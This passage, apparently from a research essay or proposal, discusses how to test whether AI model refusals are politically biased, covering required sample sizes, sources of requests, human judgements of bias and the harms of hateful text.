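Detecting the hypothetical gap between refusal rates of 10% and 2% would take about 135 requests per side, and a gap between 2% and 1% would take about 2,300. As assistants refuse less, researchers will therefore need much larger tests to show that the remaining refusals are fair. The formula treats requests as independent, so repeating one request 100 times doesn't count as 100 requests.

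To estimate burden as well as treatment, the researchers would need to know what each side actually asks for. They could use a company's anonymized records or have Republicans and Democrats write their own requests. Company records would be better, because volunteers would probably ask for less hateful text than they would in private.

The experiment should also test whether refusals look partisan to people. Participants from both parties could see the refusals of two unnamed assistants and choose the more biased one. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) used a similar forced choice, in which people and models picked which of two posts was more likely to break X's hate policy. Some participants would see only each party's total refusals, and others would also see the requests and the rule. If only the first group called the new line biased, publishing more detail might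 answer the complaint, but if both groups did, better disclosure couldn't fix the problem.

AI models shouldn't replace these participants. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers gave models left-wing or right-wing personas, and two of the larger models became more sensitive to hate speech against their own persona's side. The participants should include members of the groups that the texts describe. They could read the drafts each line lets through, such as the essay on race and intelligence, and rate how much each would make them doubt that their neighbours regard them as equals. That would measure the harm Waldron describes alongside any gain in political fairness.
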